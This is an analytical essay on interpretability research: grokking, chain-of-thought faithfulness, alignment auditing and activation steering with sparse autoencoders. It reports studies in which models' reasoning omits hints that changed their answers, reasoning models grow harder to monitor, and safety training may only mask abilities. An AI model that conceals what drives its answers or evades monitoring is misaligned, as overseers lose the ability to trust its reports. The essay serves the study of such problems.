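Most explanation methods examine a finished model. Zhao and colleagues argue in the survey that this can mislead, because some parts of the model may have mattered only earlier in training. Researchers may attribute to such a part a function it no longer has, or miss the moment when an ability emerged. As an example, the survey cites a study of copies of a language model saved during training. In one short period, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, and the training error fell steeply. The study found that the change in attention was critical for learning grammar.

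Grokking is another sudden change. A model first learns its training examples almost perfectly while still failing on new ones. Much later, with continued training on the same examples, its accuracy on new ones suddenly rises.

In *Towards Uncovering*, Zhao and colleagues describe a study of grokking in a small network that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. By analysing the parameters, the researchers found that the network had learned to use trigonometry. Numbers on a clock correspond to angles, and identities such as

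$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$$

let it add angles by multiplying and subtracting. Training had three stages. The network memorised the examples, then built the circuit for the general method, and finally removed what it had memorised. The circuit developed steadily, although accuracy on new examples jumped. Someone who tracked only accuracy would have had no warning, while someone who knew what circuit to look for could have seen the ability coming. This is the best argument for studying models during training, and it bears directly on the survey's hope of foreseeing new abilities.

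It is hard to know what to look for. The researchers identified the circuit in a tiny network trained on a task that has an exact mathematical solution. Zhao and colleagues also report that researchers disagree about what causes grokking. Some emphasise regularisation, which discourages large parameters, but others have observed grokking without it. Grokking happens sooner with more training data, and one study suggests that the huge datasets of LLMs make it less likely to happen at all.

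### Chain of thought as an explanation

Reading a model's chain of thought is a much easier way to learn how it solved a problem. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may suit large prompted models better than the older methods, but they also report evidence that a chain of thought can be unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples, and reordered the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The reordering influenced the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but the models did not mention it in their explanations.

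Another study tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 helped people predict how the models would answer related questions. People's predictions were often wrong, so the explanations had misled them about the models' behaviour. The survey concludes that making explanations more pleasing to people may not fix this.

Wu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave eight small models questions that require several facts, such as who leads the country of which an actress is a citizen. They replaced the correct reasoning with false reasoning, for example that the actress is Croatian, and measured how much of their original accuracy the models lost. A large loss means the answer depends on the written reasoning. GPT-J lost 86% to 96%, depending on the number of facts, but the newest model, Mistral-Instruct v0.2, lost only 15% to 42%.

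They conclude that chain of thought is generally a faithful explanation, and suggest that models with low scores were rejecting false information and reasoning for themselves. That may be true, but then a low score can't count as evidence of unfaithfulness. A high score shows that a model will follow reasoning someone else has written, but the model's own reasoning could still leave out an influence such as the "(A)" pattern.

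In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues, including Zhao, (2024) lengthened the reasoning in a prompt's worked examples without adding information, for instance by restating the question or checking the answer. With automatically generated examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose on six of eight datasets, including from 65.8% to 78.8% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Shortening the reasoning lowered accuracy to about the level without examples.

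Jin and colleagues also put one error into the reasoning of each example. This made little difference in arithmetic, and they conclude that the length of the reasoning matters more than its accuracy. In problems about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, a single error often disrupted the whole chain of thought.

The arithmetic result is weaker than it sounds. In the published example, the altered line reads "10 + 8 = 48", but the next line gives the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48. The errors were also in the examples, while the model wrote its own reasoning for the new question. The experiment shows that models can learn a format from flawed examples, but provides little evidence about whether their own reasoning is faithful. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate the mechanism.

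### Newer measurements of faithfulness

Since the survey, developers have introduced reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 such models with publicly available parameters on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong option. In the 10,276 cases where the hint changed the answer to that option, Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

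Young judged the reasoning in two ways, one using Claude Sonnet 4 and the other combining keyword rules with a panel of three language models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each found an acknowledgement.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Hidden data marks it as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
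| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone took it from a stolen answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All cases | 69.7 | 82.6 |

By either measure, the reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer, so the survey's warning still applies. How often this happens is uncertain because the judges' ratings differ widely, especially about the professor. With Claude as the judge, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. Earlier, Chen and colleagues (2025) had found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the difference does not show that models have improved.

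People who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rougher keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on standard test questions without them. Reasoning models in that study were more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

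An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, returned to the question of whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a similar case, such as a patient of a different age, with and without the explanation. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without it and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

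$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also helped more than those that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

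This is compatible with the discouraging result for GPT-4, because the earlier study measured how often predictions were right with an explanation, while Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations improved predictions. An explanation can improve predictions and still leave many of them wrong. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

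The benefit may also be limited to simple judgements. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that explanations from two Qwen models did not help other models predict what the Qwen models would do. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

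How far to trust a chain of thought seems to depend on whether the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. Reasoning can also be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on an answer. Written reasoning is therefore most promising as evidence on hard problems, but models need it for fewer and fewer problems. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without any chain of thought than earlier models, and that its reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning remained readable and informative.

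## Aligning and auditing models

Developers align assistant models mainly through human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This works only if people can tell which answers are good. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues warn that human feedback is "becoming powerless" to govern these systems as they grow. They suggest supplementing human feedback with audits that use explanation tools, an idea they credit to a 2023 post by Sammy Martin on the forum LessWrong. They also recommend external oversight committees and transparency regulations.

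The reasoning is plausible, since a rater who sees a convincing answer can't tell whether the model reached it in an acceptable way, and a tool that examined the model's processing could provide that information. Zhao and colleagues mention tracing outputs to training data, visualizing attention to reveal gender stereotypes, and using probes to show whether a model has encoded an objectionable association. But they describe no audit in which such a tool found something that ordinary testing had missed, and they don't measure how human feedback weakens with scale.

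The closest evidence in the survey comes from XMD, a system that lets people correct a text classifier's explanations instead of its answers. If the classifier relied on an irrelevant word, the user marks the word, and the system retrains the classifier to rely on it less. This improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of text by up to 18%. Feedback on reasons can therefore supplement feedback on answers. However, people can easily judge a text classifier's answers themselves, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that are too hard for them to judge.

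### What alignment training changes

An auditor needs to know whether alignment training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model not to show it. The survey by Zhao and colleagues suggests the second. They conclude that a model gains most of its knowledge in pre-training, the first round of training on raw text. Fine-tuning on instructions then helps activate this knowledge, and reinforcement learning can bring the model closer to human values.

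Their main evidence is LIMA, which performed very well after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The survey describes its performance as comparable to GPT-4's. The researchers hypothesised that fine-tuning had mainly taught it a style and format of interaction. This is probably right about LIMA, because a thousand examples can contain only a small part of such a model's knowledge, but fine-tuning on far more data might still add knowledge.

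Research on imitation supports the same conclusion. When developers fine-tuned weaker models on ChatGPT's answers, the models picked up its style and followed instructions better, but they did not become more factual or better at coding. A rater who mostly notices style could easily overestimate such a model.

In *Towards Uncovering*, Zhao and colleagues discuss a study that compared models' internals before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models kept all the capabilities they had learned in pre-training. Fine-tuning only added "wrappers", small changes in the feed-forward layers that altered how the models used those capabilities. The researchers could remove a wrapper by deleting a few neurons or by retraining the model on an unrelated task.

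Zhao and colleagues see this as a potential safety concern for current alignment methods. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with making a weapon. If the training only adds a wrapper, the model still has the knowledge, and anyone with access to the parameters might recover it. A company that fine-tunes the model on its own legal documents might remove the wrapper by accident. The study used artificial tasks with precisely defined rules, so it does not establish that safety training in commercial assistants also adds only a wrapper. But it gives auditors a reason to look inside a model, since testing its answers can't show whether an ability is missing or hidden.

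### Steering a model from the inside

Explanations can also help to change a model's behaviour. In representation engineering, researchers find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then shift the activations along it. The simplest way to find the direction is to run texts with and without the concept through the model and subtract the average activations:

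$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}.$$

Here $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average for texts with the concept and $\bar{h}^{-}$ the average for texts without it. While the model is writing, the researcher replaces each activation $h$ at a chosen layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it.

Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the activations for honest texts average $(3, 1)$ and those for dishonest texts average $(1, 1)$, the direction is the difference, $(2, 0)$. Steering an activation of $(0, 4)$ with a strength of 1.5 then gives $(3, 4)$, which changes only the first number, the one that encodes honesty.

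The survey describes an experiment in which adding such a direction made a model's output honest and subtracting it made the model lie. This is better evidence than a successful probe because it shows the direction affects what the model writes. Zhao and colleagues call the approach promising but say researchers still need to establish its strengths and weaknesses.

*Towards Uncovering* covers several related ways to remove unwanted behaviour:

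- **Gender bias.** Researchers scored attention heads for how strongly they contributed to specific stereotypes. Masking the heads with high scores reduced the model's gender bias.
- **Lying.** Researchers instructed a LLaMA model to lie and used probes to find heads whose activations differed between true and false answers. They then replaced the activations of those heads with ones from honest runs. This identified heads in five layers that helped to cause the lying.
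- **Toxicity.** Feed-forward layers make some words more likely by adding vectors to the model's internal state. Researchers found vectors that promoted toxic language, worked out which dimensions they had in common, and subtracted those.

Zhao and colleagues do not report how far bias or toxicity fell in these studies, or what else changed. They also point out that most research on changing representations changes them only while the model is running, and that researchers have barely studied permanent changes. A temporary change protects users only while someone keeps applying it.

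### Zhao's own steering experiments

Subtracting averages captures every difference between the two sets of texts, including accidental ones. In the example above, suppose the honest texts also happened to be about geography, which the second number represents. Their average might then be $(3, 5)$, and the direction would be $(2, 4)$. Steering with it would push the model twice as strongly towards geography as towards honesty.

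Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to remove this kind of noise in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature has one meaning. The autoencoder can also turn the features back into approximate activations. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) trained one that turns 4,096 activations of a Llama model into 65,536 features, of which 256 are active at a time.

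Zhao's method first runs both sets of texts through the model and the autoencoder. It then ranks the features by how differently they respond to the two sets. As Morise describes the ranking, the score of feature $j$ is the difference between its average activations divided by its standard deviation:

$$s_j = \frac{\bar{z}_j^{+}-\bar{z}_j^{-}}{\sigma_j}.$$

A feature that rises by 2 and normally varies by 1 scores 2, while one that rises by 3 but normally varies by 10 scores 0.3. The method rebuilds the activations, emphasizing the highest-ranked features. It then computes the direction from the rebuilt activations, either by subtracting averages or by training a linear probe.

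Zhao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B and report that it raised steering success by 4 to 16 percentage points. But they did not compare steering with asking the model to show the concept. *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2025), an earlier paper by Zhao and other coauthors, addressed the unreliability of single directions by modelling a concept as a Gaussian distribution of directions.

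Morise later made the missing comparison on a different task. A model had to ask one question about a debate topic, and steering was meant to determine the kind of question. Another language model judged which kind each question was. The table shows the percentage of Gemma-2-9B's questions that were of the intended kind. Morise reimplemented Zhao's method and applied it at two of the model's 42 layers.

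| Intended question | Prompting | Zhao's method, layer 20 | Zhao's method, layer 31 | Morise's method, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 97.5 | 75.5 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| Causes | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Scope | 25.5 | 75.5 | 59.5 | 92.5 |
| Consequences | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 96.0 |
| Implementation | 75.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Evidence | 91.0 | 85.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Alternatives | 91.0 | 79.5 | 95.5 | 94.0 |

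Zhao's method averages 88.4% at layer 31, against 82.0% for prompting. Most of the lead comes from questions about scope, where prompting did very badly. Without them, the averages are 93.2% and 91.4%. The comparison also favours steering, because Morise tried a range of strengths and reported the best result for each kind of question, while the prompt had no strength to adjust. Still, Zhao's method worked when someone else used it on a task it was not designed for, which the original experiment could not show.

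### Do sparse autoencoders beat simple methods?

A larger comparison was less favourable to sparse autoencoders in general. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering methods on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts for each layer they studied. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

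$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which punishes a method for doing badly on any of them. An answer with two perfect ratings and a 1 for fluency scores 1.5, and an answer that leaves out the concept scores 0. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half, so they avoided the advantage that Morise gave to steering.

Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than directions computed by subtracting averages. The benchmark also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, which matters more for an audit. Methods that use the model's activations did best at this. Subtracting averages was among the strongest, but sparse autoencoders again did worse.

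Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders. Features come without names, so the benchmark relied on descriptions written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. If a feature was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", they gave it that label. They kept the 50 best matches and tested whether activating each feature made the model write about its label.

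With these labels, features from several forums steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, though prompting still worked better. Part of the improvement came from choosing better features, since the selected features also steered better than random ones under their original labels. The new labels were probably also easier to write about, because prompting improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so they showed that some features work well, but not that a usable feature exists for every concept a developer might want to control.

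They accept that prompting may be hard to beat, because developers train these models to follow instructions. They describe steering with features as a form of "controlled" damage to the model, which makes steering less useful in products than in research. But prompting can fail as a safety measure, because the model may not follow the prompt or a user may persuade it not to. A comparison on cooperative requests doesn't test how well prompting and steering hold up against someone trying to defeat them.

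The best method also depends on the task. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, found that steering with a single autoencoder feature beat subtracting averages on mathematical reasoning. Subtracting averages was better at making a model answer in JSON, a data format: it succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the best single feature. Xie ran each experiment once, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

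Xie's results also show that a feature's label may reveal little about its effect. Three features had descriptions related to JSON, but steering with one of them never produced valid JSON. Two others had descriptions that seemed unrelated to lowercase letters, but steering with either made the model write in lowercase more than 91% of the time, compared with 80% for a direct instruction. Similarly, when Morise steered a model away from harmful answers, only four of the ten most influential features were clearly about safety or refusal. The other six responded to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing".

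### Side effects

Steering towards one concept can disturb others. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, examined 300 features in each of four models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, Duan measured whether steering pushed the output in the same direction in different texts and how many other features it changed. Steering the same feature could have inconsistent effects and often changed unrelated features. Duan also cites earlier work in which steering improved a targeted safety behaviour but made the model worse at other things.

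Duan then tried to predict these problems before steering, using statistics such as how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features. The predictions beat simple baselines, but their practical value varied by model. In GPT-2-small, features that Duan predicted to be clean were more consistent and disturbed fewer other features. In Pythia-70M they were reliably better only in consistency, and in Llama only in how little they disturbed other features. The benefit in Gemma-2-2B was partial. A developer would therefore have to repeat the validation for each model. The models tested are also much smaller than the ones that cause the most concern.

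### What explanations add to an audit

Auditors usually look for bias by writing prompts and comparing the answers. In *Towards Uncovering*, Zhao and colleagues argue that a finite set of prompts can capture only biases that people already recognise. A tester who thinks of gender and occupation will write prompts about nurses and engineers, and may never discover that the model gives worse advice to people who write in a regional dialect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that representation engineering could help find unrecognised biases.

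The usual techniques of representation engineering have the same limitation, because someone must collect examples of a bias before computing a direction or training a probe for it. These techniques can show that a known bias persists inside a model whose answers look fair, but they don't find a bias that nobody has thought of.

Sparse autoencoders are more promising here because they learn features without labelled examples, so an auditor could find something unexpected among them. But Jørgensen and Hansen note that the features may not cover every concept in a model, and they cite research showing that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If an auditor finds no feature for deception, the model may still have the concept. Someone also has to label the features correctly, and the steering experiments show how often a label can mislead. None of these studies tested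 whether an autoencoder helps an auditor find a fault that other methods miss, so Zhao and colleagues' 2024 verdict that progress was "relatively modest" still seems fair.

Public documents contain little information about how much interpretability evidence counts in actual safety assessments. In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It lists as public evidence Anthropic's report, Anthropic's published document on the model's properties, outside research, METR's own estimate of how long a software task the model can complete, and preliminary results from unreleased tests. Anthropic also shared non-public evidence. The public list has no separate entry for interpretability, although the listed documents and research may include some interpretability evidence.

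These assessments also cover risks well beyond the stereotypes and toxic language addressed in most of the work that Zhao and her coauthors review. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. To assess the first, an auditor would have to find out whether a model might act against its developer's wishes in situations that no test has reproduced. Making a model write about baseball or in JSON is a much easier problem, because anyone can see from the output whether it worked.
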